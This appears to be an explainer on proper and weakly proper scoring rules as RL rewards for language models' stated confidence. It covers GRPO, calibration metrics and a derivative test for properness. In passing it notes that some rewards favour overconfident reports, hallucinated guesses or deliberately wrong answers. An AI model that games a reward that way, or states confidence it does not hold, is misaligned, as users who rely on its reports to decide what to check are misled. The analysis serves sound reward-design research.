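# Weakly proper rewards and why they do not train precise, honest confidence reports in AI

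## Confidence reports and the rewards that train them

Language models can state how sure they are of an answer, as a number or in a phrase such as "almost certain". People use these statements to decide which answers to trust and which to check. Developers train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores each response and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Whether a model learns to state its confidence accurately depends a good deal on whether the reward function gives accurate statements higher scores. A reward is weakly proper if an honest report scores at least as high on average as any other report, and strictly proper if it scores higher on average than every other report.

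Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and after each answer it states a probability that the answer is right. Over many attempts, what average reward does it get for stating 70%, 90% or 100%?

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Under this correctness-only reward, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for all three statements.

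By contrast, a Brier penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% brings a penalty of 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so stating 70% gives the highest expected reward.

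If the penalty were the plain gap, without the square, each extra point of stated confidence would lower the penalty by a point 70% of the time and raise it by a point only 30% of the time. The best policy would then be to report 100%.

| Stated confidence | Correctness-only reward | Brier penalty | Plain-gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
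| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

A *report* is a model's statement about its own belief or conduct, here a probability q that its answer is correct. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a score. If the rule gives a score of f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). The rule is *strictly proper* if, for every p, the report q = p has a higher expected score than any other report. It is *weakly proper* if no report ever has a higher expected score than q = p, but for some p another report ties with it. It is *improper* if, for some p, another report has a higher expected score than q = p. Of the three columns, the Brier penalty is strictly proper, the plain-gap penalty is improper, and the correctness-only reward is weakly proper. The correctness-only reward is the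 most extreme case of a weakly proper rule, because every report from 0 to 100% has the same expected score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has produced an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the true probability that it is correct is objectively 1 or 0. A predictor with limited information can still be unsure. In the example, 70% is the right report for a model that cannot tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones. If it can partly tell, the honest report is higher on some attempts and lower on others, and a strictly proper rule gives those varied reports a higher average reward than a steady 70%.

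### Where the terms come from, and a trap in them

Scoring rules come from weather forecasting. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the squared penalty in 1950 to grade probability forecasts. I. J. Good described the general idea of a score that rewards honest probabilities in 1952, and the word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. During the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the rules spread to economics and psychology, and Leonard Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The modern reference is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (2007), which appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and covers forecasts of almost any kind of quantity, not only yes-or-no events.

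Many authors use "proper" for the weak condition, which is easy to misread. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in the technical-report version of *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "proper" if the honest forecast scores at least as well as every other forecast, and "strictly proper" if only the honest forecast reaches the maximum. Damani and colleagues use the same weak inequality, but reversed because they treat the score as a penalty to minimize. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, instead uses "proper" for the strict condition and "weakly proper" for a rule with several best reports.

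A rule that gives the same reward for every confidence report satisfies the weak inequality, so the correctness-only reward is a proper scoring rule for confidence in Gneiting and Raftery's sense. Readers therefore can't infer anything about honest reports from the claim that a training reward "is proper" until they know which sense of the word the author means.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, distinguish the two conditions, but their summary table is easy to misread. It marks the correctness-only reward "Weak" and the Brier score on its own "No" in a column that grades several properties together. One of these is that the reward must not give a model more reward for answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier score alone lacks this property, but it is still strictly proper, so the "No" does not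 mean that it is worse than the correctness-only reward at eliciting honesty.

### How a checkable answer becomes a training signal

The correctness-only reward became popular through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open methods for the later stages of language-model training, introduced the name. Earlier methods scored responses with a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and none otherwise.

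Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give a well-documented example, the training of a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model samples several responses to the same question. Guo and colleagues used 16 responses for each of 32 questions, so 512 responses per round.
2. A program checks the answers. For mathematics the model puts its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. For programming problems the checker runs the code against test cases.
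3. The training algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, a number for how much better the response did than a baseline.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in responses with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then samples the next batch.

This works very well for raising accuracy. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% correct on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Its reward had one part for accuracy and one for following the required response format, and neither depended on confidence.

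The algorithm behind step 3 was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It takes its baseline from the other responses to the same question, where the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a separate network to estimate one. The formula is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the model samples ten responses to the earlier question with the 70% success rate and seven are right, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each right response gets an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. These advantages are the same whether a response states 70% confidence, 100% confidence or no confidence level. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a right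 response ends with "confidence: 100%", the tokens of that phrase therefore get +0.65, as do the tokens of the solution.

When nearly all responses receive the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the one that differs an advantage that is large in magnitude. With nine right responses and one wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −3. When all ten are right, every reward equals the mean and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The full GRPO objective also limits how far a single update can go, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, although Damani and colleagues omit that penalty in their experiments.

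### Stated confidence and token probability

Two measures of a model's confidence are easy to confuse. *Stated confidence*, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the report of confidence a model writes in its response. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the text it generates. A model can write "I am 60% sure" after an answer whose tokens it produced with probability 0.99.

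A correctness-only reward does affect token probability. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on models that choose among fixed options, explains why: the expected reward equals the probability the model puts on the correct option, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and B, the only alternative, has a 40% chance. Sampling A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.6. The reward therefore favours a token probability of 1 on an answer that is right 60% of the time. This is sensible for picking answers, but the token probability no longer expresses the doubt. The same reward also gives the model no incentive to state 60%, or any other number, as its confidence.

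A model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer agree little on individual questions. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to answer classification questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with the probability each model gave its chosen option. The average correlation across questions was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was low partly because models trained to follow instructions often had token probabilities close to 1 and stated confidence near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the token probability as the correct value for stated confidence, since it is often badly calibrated itself.

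The token probability of an answer also depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token-probability score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. On both main metrics, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. An unqualified claim that models "know more than they say" deserves some suspicion if it rests on one such comparison.

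*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a hybrid test that takes the token probabilities of the digits in the model's confidence statement and averages over them. The result is a finer measure of the reported confidence than the one digit the model happens to write, but it can be confused with the probability of the answer, which it does not measure.

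### Measuring whether confidence is any good

*Calibration* means that confidence matches how often answers are right. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. ECE groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

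*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so halving every confidence value leaves it unchanged but can make ECE much worse. The *Brier score* is the squared penalty from the opening example, averaged over answers, and lower is better.

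Now take ten invented answers, seven right and three wrong, and three models that gave the same answers with different confidence.

| Model | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.16 | 1 | 0.034 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Model A has a perfect ECE because all ten of its answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. But its confidence reports don't help someone who has time to check only three answers choose which three. Model B's reports would lead that person straight to the mistakes, even though its ECE is worse than A's.

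The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists A's behaviour among its "degenerate" cases of calibration. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE for this reason. Meteorologists have long known about the same problem. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated by construction, but Gneiting and Raftery say such forecasts often lack *sharpness*, meaning they are not concentrated enough to be informative.

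The Brier score reflects both faults. It equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the outcomes (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), minus a term for how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, plus a term for miscalibration. Both terms are zero for Model A, so its score is 0.21. Model B's score is 0.21 − 0.21 + 0.034 = 0.034, and Model C's is 0.21 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.30.

Real models show the same split between the metrics. Damani and colleagues extracted confidence in several ways from one RLVR-trained model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55. The average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The probe had the better ECE and also the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.36. But the model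 was right 63% of the time, so stating 63% on every question would have scored 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23, a little better than the probe. The token probabilities were far too high but carried more information about which answers were wrong. Rescaling could bring them down, but it could not make the probe better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

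## How to check whether a reward is strictly proper

A developer can find out whether a reward is strictly proper from its formula, before any training. With c for the stated confidence, p for the chance of a right answer, and f and g for the rewards of right and wrong answers, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c).

The check is to find which values of c make E highest for each fixed value of p. A short program can do this for every whole percentage, which may be the safest method for a reward that exists only as code. For a reward with a smooth formula, Tan and colleagues give a test that takes a few lines of calculus.

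### The derivative test

Write f′(c) and g′(c) for the rates at which the two rewards change as c rises. The expected reward then changes at the rate p·f′(c) + (1 − p)·g′(c). If the honest report is among the best, this rate must be zero at c = p, because otherwise the model could do better by stating slightly more or slightly less than p. Setting the rate to zero for every p and rearranging gives f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c. Tan and colleagues call this common ratio h(c), so that

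f′(c) = (c − 1)·h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c).

Putting these back into the rate of change of E leaves

dE/dc = (c − p)·h(c).

If h is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls, so the honest report is the only best one and the reward is strictly proper. If h is zero over an interval, the expected reward is constant there, and the interval is a flat region. A single point where h touches zero does not stop the reward from being strictly proper. If h is positive anywhere, a model can raise its expected reward by moving its report away from p, so the reward is improper. The reward is also improper if the two ratios differ, because then no h exists.

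The Brier score gives f(c) = −(1 − c)² for a right answer and g(c) = −c² for a wrong one. Dividing f′(c) = 2(1 − c) by c − 1 gives −2, as does dividing g′(c) = −2c by c, so h is −2 at every confidence level. The log score gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so its h is −1/(c(1 − c)), which is −4 at 50% confidence and about −101 at 99%. Under the correctness-only reward, f and g are constant, so h is zero at every confidence level.

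Adding a reward that depends only on correctness does not change h, because that reward does not vary with the stated confidence and its derivative is therefore zero. It neither creates nor removes an incentive to state confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues, for example, train with the Brier score plus 1 point for a right answer, and h is −2, the same as for the Brier score alone. The size of h still matters in practice. If a developer shrinks the Brier part to a hundredth of its size, h becomes −0.02. The reward is still strictly proper, but a model that is right 70% of the time and states 100% now loses only 0.0009 in expected reward.

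Other changes can stop a reward from being strictly proper. The log score is minus infinity for a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence, so developers have to limit it. They can clip the report, treating everything above 99% as 99% and everything below 1% as 1%. The reward is then flat in those two narrow ranges and unchanged elsewhere. Capping the penalty, say at −3, looks similar but is much worse, because it makes the reward improper. Above about 95% confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer stops growing, while the reward for a right answer still rises slightly. A model with a 90% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.325 if it states 90% and −0.30 if it states 100%. The capped reward fails the derivative test because the two ratios differ above about 95%.

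Gneiting and Raftery warn of a similar problem with skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast. Skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. It is safest to test the reward as the training code computes it, after any clipping and rescaling.

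Models usually state a whole number between 0 and 100, so they may not be able to report p exactly. Tan and colleagues prove that if h is negative everywhere, the best available report is always one of the two allowed values on either side of p, though not necessarily the nearer one. Suppose a model can only say 50% or 99%, and its answer has an 80% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, 99% is better because it is closer to 80%. Under the log score, 50% is better (−0.69 against −0.93) because the penalty for a wrong answer at 99% is so large. The difference hardly matters with 101 allowed values, but it could with a few verbal phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain".

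The test also holds p fixed, even though a model can lower its chance of being right by answering wrongly on purpose. A strictly proper reward can still make that worthwhile.

### Honest scores as a curve

The derivative test is a recent form of a much older result. Tan and colleagues credit a related 1966 theorem to Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill. Leonard Savage's 1971 account, which Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous, does not require smooth formulas and is easier to picture.

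For a fixed report, say 90%, the expected reward plotted against the true probability p is a straight line from g(0.9) at p = 0 to f(0.9) at p = 1. Every other report has its own line. Let G(p) = E(p, p) be the expected reward of the honest report. If the reward is proper, no report does better than the honest one at any p, so G is the upper edge of all these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, which means that it is straight or bends upward.

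Each report's line touches G at the point where that report is honest. If G curves everywhere, the line touches it only there, and for every other p some other report is better. But if G has a straight segment, all the reports within it share the same line, so they have the same expected reward and the segment is a flat region. For the correctness-only reward, G(p) = p, which is one straight segment from 0 to 1.

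Gneiting and Raftery's theorem has two conditions. The curve G must be strictly convex, and the scores must come from the lines that touch it. A reward that penalizes the plain gap between confidence and outcome meets the first condition but fails the second. Under this reward, the expected reward of an honest report is −2p(1 − p), which is strictly convex and twice the curve of the Brier score. At p = 0.7 an honest report earns −0.42 on average, but a report of 100% earns −0.30, so the line for that report passes above the curve. Checking that the honest scores form a convex curve is therefore not enough to show that a reward is strictly proper.

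Read in the other direction, the theorem is a recipe for making rewards. Choose any strictly convex curve G with slope G′ and set

f(c) = G(c) + (1 − c)·G′(c) and g(c) = G(c) − c·G′(c).

With G(c) = c² this gives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. The curvature of G, its second derivative, turns out to be −h, so the curve and the derivative test contain the same information. (Readers who look up the 2005 report should know that one passage in it prints the Brier curve as 2p(1 − p), without the minus sign it needs to be convex.)

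Noarov studies a second use of curvature. Suppose a forecaster can run simulations to estimate p, and each one takes effort. After n simulations, the expected gain from one more is roughly p(1 − p)/(2n²) times the curvature of G. Where G is straight, the gain is zero, so the forecaster has no reason to find out what p is or to report it accurately. If something similar is true of language models, then where G is straight, the reward also gives them no incentive to reason about how likely an answer is to be right.

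### Honest scores as a mixture of thresholds

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that one can build essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event from simple decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the theorem with the example of Alice, who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she loses 1 unit in rain and 2 in dry weather. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 units in rain and nothing in dry weather. She should therefore carry it if her probability of rain is above 40%.

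This decision depends only on whether Alice's probability is above or below 40%. She carries the umbrella at both 45% and 95%, with the same expected loss. A score that penalizes her for the consequences is therefore proper, since she can't do better than to act on her true probability, but it doesn't distinguish between probabilities on the same side of 40%. Levinstein calls such a rule "merely proper", which here means weakly proper.

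Now suppose that Alice doesn't know which decision she will face. It might have a threshold of 10%, or 40%, or 85%. Her expected loss is then a weighted sum over thresholds, in which the weight of each depends on how likely that decision is and how much is at stake. Up to a change of scale, a threshold t works like this:

- If the event happens and the report was t or lower, the loss is 1 − t.
- If the event does not happen and the report was above t, the loss is t.
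- Otherwise there is no loss.

With finitely many thresholds, the total stays constant as the report moves between one threshold and the next. Gneiting and Raftery show that the rule is strictly proper exactly when every open interval, however short, has some weight, so that any change in the report crosses thresholds that affect the total. A constant weight gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is large near 0 and 1, gives the log score. For smooth rules the weight at t is −h(t), so this condition also agrees with the derivative test.

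This version also gives the flat regions a meaning. Leaving a gap in the weights amounts to assuming that nobody will ever make a decision that depends on a threshold in that gap. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Levinstein doubts that any decision about rain depends on whether the probability is above or below 5%, though for the risk of a house fire, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal to someone buying insurance. The correctness-only reward has no thresholds, so using it to score confidence amounts to assuming that no one will ever act on the confidence a model states. That assumption is false when users rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

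### Six rewards compared

Here are the expected values of six rewards for five possible reports, when the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Reward | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% | Kind | What a best report reveals about p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Weakly proper | Nothing |
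| 1 point for the right side of 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Weakly proper | Whether p is above 50% |
| Brier score on three bands | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 | Weakly proper | Which third of the scale p is in |
| Brier score | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.30 | Strictly proper | p itself |
| Log score | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ | Strictly proper | p itself |
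| Absolute difference (plain gap) | −0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.30 | Improper | Whether p is above 50%, by way of a false number |

The second reward gives a point if the model states more than 50% and is right, or less than 50% and is wrong. Gneiting and Raftery call the general version the zero-one score, and meteorologists call its average the success rate. Its only threshold is at 50%, and its curve of honest scores is two straight segments that meet there in a V. Training on this reward encourages a model to tell likely answers from unlikely ones, but the model earns the same reward for stating 70% as for stating 99%.

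The third reward rounds the stated confidence to the middle of its band (one sixth, one half or five sixths) and applies the Brier score to the result. It has two thresholds, at one third and two thirds, and each has the total weight that the ordinary Brier score spreads over the interval between the two neighbouring midpoints. Finer bands would give more thresholds and shorter flat regions. With a hundred bands, the reward would be strictly proper for practical purposes.

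A reward can also be improper when the model reports its confidence in bands. Suppose a developer defines "low" as below 50%, "medium" as 50% to 90% and "high" as above 90%, and scores them as 25%, 70% and 95%. If a model is right 85% of the time, its honest report is "medium". But 85% is closer to 95% than to 70%, so the Brier score gives the model a higher average reward for saying "high". To avoid this under the Brier score, the border between two bands has to lie halfway between the values at which they are scored.

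The absolute difference between a stated probability and the outcome is not strictly proper, although its square, the Brier penalty, is. People may keep returning to it because it looks like the most natural measure. Levinstein gives an example with an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Someone who gives each colour a probability of one third is off by two thirds on the colour drawn and by one third on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. Someone who gives every colour a probability of zero is off by only 1, whichever ball is drawn. The absolute difference therefore favours the second set of probabilities, which is incoherent because it does not add up to 1.

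The absolute difference rewards reporting the median of the possible outcomes, while the squared difference rewards reporting the mean. If an answer is right 70% of the time, and outcomes are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.7 but the median is 1, so the absolute difference favors a report of 100%. Tan and colleagues mention a published reward that uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and they count it among those that do not satisfy proper scoring. The smoothing should make the error smaller, however. For example, if the reward compares confidence with the share of right answers in eight attempts, the median share at p = 0.7 is six out of eight. The best report is then 75%, which is still wrong but much closer to 70% than 100% is.

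### One 0/1 reward, three kinds of report

Whether a reward is proper depends on which report is meant. For example, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else affects three expressions of a model's uncertainty differently.

Under a correctness-only reward, the expected reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, as the first row of the table shows. If stated confidence rises during training with this reward, something other than the expected reward of the report must be the cause.

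This reward is improper for token probability, as the previous section showed for a model choosing between two options. If the options have a 70% and a 30% chance of being right, and the model generates the likelier one with probability q, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The formula is the absolute-difference scoring rule in the last row of the table plus 1, so it has the same fault.

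Gneiting and Raftery call the corresponding rule for forecasts of a continuous quantity the linear score. They show that a forecaster whose true belief is a bell curve does better by announcing a narrow block around its peak. For the standard bell curve, the honest forecast has an expected score of about 0.28, and a very narrow block gets close to 0.40. In contrast, pretraining usually teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text using the log score of the token that actually follows, which is strictly proper. So the two stages of training push token probabilities in different directions whenever the model is unsure of the answer.

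The third kind of report, "I don't know", gets 0 under the 0/1 reward, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets 0.01 on average. Saying "I don't know" is therefore never better than guessing, and it ties only if the model has no chance of being right. Tan and colleagues cite work by Adam Kalai and colleagues that connects this incentive to guess with high rates of hallucination. A penalty for wrong answers can change the comparison by lowering the average reward for guessing.

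### A 0/1 payout that does elicit honest confidence

It would be a mistake to blame all this on the fact that the reward takes only two values. Experimental economists have a rule that also pays out all or nothing and is nevertheless strictly proper. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, describe it for any quantity one might want to predict. For a probability it goes like this:

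1. A person reports a probability c that an event will happen.
2. The experimenter observes the outcome and computes the Brier penalty.
3. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The person wins a fixed prize if the penalty is smaller than the random number, and otherwise gets nothing, or a smaller prize.

The chance of winning is 1 minus the penalty. For example, a penalty of 0.09 is smaller than the random number 91% of the time. If the event has a 70% chance, a report of 70% wins with probability 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. A report of 90% wins with probability 0.75, and a report of 100% with probability 0.70. These are the Brier scores from the table with 1 added. The correctness-only reward is also either 1 or 0, but the chance of getting the 1 is 0.70 for every report. A two-valued reward is strictly proper when reporting the true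 probability always gives a better chance of the higher value than any other report.

Economists wanted this rule because people dislike risk. Suppose someone receives 1 minus the Brier penalty in money, and their satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the amount. If they think an event has a 70% chance, their best report is about 65%, because moving the report towards 50% makes the two possible payments more alike. When they can only win or lose a single fixed prize, they do best by making the prize as likely as possible, which means reporting 70%, whatever their attitude to risk.

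Franklin Allen proposed a lottery of this kind for probabilities in 1987, and Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele developed a similar method independently of Hossain and Okui. Tests on people have given mixed results. Reinhard Selten and colleagues reported in 1999 that paying people in lottery chances did not make them behave as if they were indifferent to risk, and that it did worse than paying them in money. In an earlier version of their article, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and stated the chance of drawing a particular colour. Each student did this once under the ordinary quadratic rule, paid in money, and once under the binarized rule, with the stakes set so that an honest report had the same expected payment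 in both. The reports were closer to the true chances under the binarized rule. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten forecasts, and the two rules did about equally well.

The lottery is of little use for training a model. Reinforcement learning that maximizes average reward is already indifferent to risk, so the ordinary Brier score provides the same incentive with less noise. At an honest report of 70%, the binarized reward has about five times the variance of the Brier score.

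## What training does to a report when the reward is flat

Under a correctness-only reward, every confidence report gets the same average reward. The training algorithm still changes the report at every update, because it reinforces or suppresses whole responses, including the words that state the confidence. These changes can make high confidence more or less likely, but they average to zero, so a steady trend in stated confidence must have another cause.

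### Why the average update is zero

Suppose a model has written its reasoning and its answer and now has to state a confidence of 60%, 80% or 95%. For each value i the network computes a raw score, the *logit* η_i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j).

Let u_i be the expected reward if the model states value i. The average reward is then J = Σ_i π_i·u_i. A small increase in η_i raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers each other π_j at the rate π_i·π_j, so

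∂J/∂η_i = π_i(1 − π_i)·u_i − Σ_{j≠i} π_i·π_j·u_j = π_i·(u_i − J).

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* states this formula for a Brier reward, but the derivation works for any reward. A value becomes more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. If every u_i is the same, J equals each u_i and every gradient is zero, whatever the probabilities are.

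Here is an example in which the answer has a 50% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Probability of stating it | Correctness-only: expected reward | Correctness-only: gradient | Brier: expected reward | Brier: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.453 | −0.032 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.340 | +0.018 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.260 | +0.014 |

The Brier reward moves probability away from a report of 95%, while the correctness-only reward doesn't change the probability of any report. Although 60% is a better report than 80%, the Brier reward raises the logit of 80% faster because the model rarely says 60%. This rarity slows training even when the reward is strictly proper.

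The result holds only if the grading program ignores the stated confidence and the model states its confidence after its answer, so that the confidence cannot affect the answer. The reward is then fixed before the model chooses a number. A reward for correct formatting still meets the first condition if it only requires a number to be present, because every number gets the same reward.

The same holds for all the parameters of a real network, not only for three logits. The probabilities of the possible confidence statements always sum to 1, so a parameter change that makes some of them more likely makes others less likely by the same total. When the reward is flat, the advantage for a given answer is the same whichever confidence statement follows, so the confidence tokens' contribution to the update averages to zero.

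Training doesn't reinforce a report of 95% on average, even though models often state 95% more readily after right answers and right answers get positive advantages. This is because the update depends on how often the model states 95% in that same context. Suppose the model states 95% nine times in ten after a particular right solution, and the advantage is +1 whichever confidence it states. When the model says 95%, the update pushes the logit of 95% up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When it says something else, the update pushes that logit down by 0.9. The average push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

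One small exception is that the original form of GRPO divides each response's update by the response's length, so a wordier confidence statement gets slightly less weight. This hardly matters in a response of several thousand tokens.

### If the confidence comes before the answer

The second condition fails if the model states its confidence before solving the problem. The grading program still ignores the number, but the solution may depend on it. Suppose a model checks its work after writing "60%" and gets 80% of answers right, but skips the check after writing "95%" and gets 70% right. If it initially writes "95%" nine times in ten and "60%" otherwise, J is 0.71. The gradient is 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.71) = +0.009 for "60%" and −0.009 for "95%".

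Training would therefore make this model underconfident. It would say 60% and be right 80% of the time, because reporting low confidence led it to do useful checking. If reporting high confidence led to better solutions instead, the same formula would favour high confidence. In both cases, training favours the number for its effect on the solution, and its accuracy as a forecast has no effect on the gradient.

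Training also reinforces remarks within the reasoning, such as "I'm not sure about this step", if they tend to come before a successful correction. So a correctness-only reward can shape the tone of a model's reasoning even when it doesn't shape the confidence number the model gives at the end.

Training can also shift stated confidence indirectly, by changing the reasoning that precedes it. For example, a model might state 95% confidence after a tidy derivation, when it is right 80% of the time, and 70% after a messy one, when it is right 50% of the time. If training raises the share of tidy derivations from 50% to 90%, average confidence rises from 82.5% to 92.5%, even though the model still states the same confidence after each kind of derivation. Accuracy rises from 65% to 77%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 17.5 to 15.5 percentage points. A rise in average confidence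 is therefore weak evidence of growing overconfidence unless one also knows how accuracy changed.

### One group worked by hand

Individual updates can be nonzero even when their average is zero. For example, one GRPO group might contain four responses to the same question, each stating its confidence after the answer.

| Response | Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
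| 1 | Right | 95% | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Right | 80% | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Wrong | 95% | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 60% | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages of the two 95% reports cancel. The 80% report gets +1 and the 60% report gets −1. Suppose the four responses share the same confidence logits and start with the probabilities in the previous table. A step of 0.1 on the logits then raises the chance of saying 80% from 30% to 32.4% and lowers the chance of saying 60% from 10% to 8.9%.

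Half of these answers are wrong, so 60% was the most accurate of the three reports, but by chance the update made it less likely. The model could just as easily have said 60% after the right answer and 80% after the wrong one, which would have reversed the update. On average, 80% appears 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times among the two right answers and 0.6 times among the two wrong ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel.

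Over a long run, however, random changes to the report can add up. Each update starts where the last one stopped, and a flat reward doesn't correct earlier changes, so the logits follow a random walk. If every update moved the gap between two logits by 0.1 in a random direction, the gap would typically have shifted by about 1 after 100 updates, enough to change the odds between the two reports by a factor of 2.7. Real batches contain many questions, which makes the steps smaller, but real runs can also be longer. This drift should go in different directions in runs with different random seeds, so distinguishing it from a real trend takes more than one run.

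Noise does not push reports towards any particular value, but it can change how spread out they are. Spread is usually measured by *entropy*, which is zero if the model always gives the same report and highest if it gives every report equally often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how one update changes entropy on average when the reward is random. With two options, entropy falls if the likelier one has a probability below 82.4% and rises if it is above that. A model that reports 95% confidence seven times in ten and 80% otherwise would tend to settle on one of the two reports. If it reported 95% nine times in ten, it would tend to drift towards a more even mix. The effect is small because it scales with the square of the step size, and it applies only without clipping, which is discussed below.

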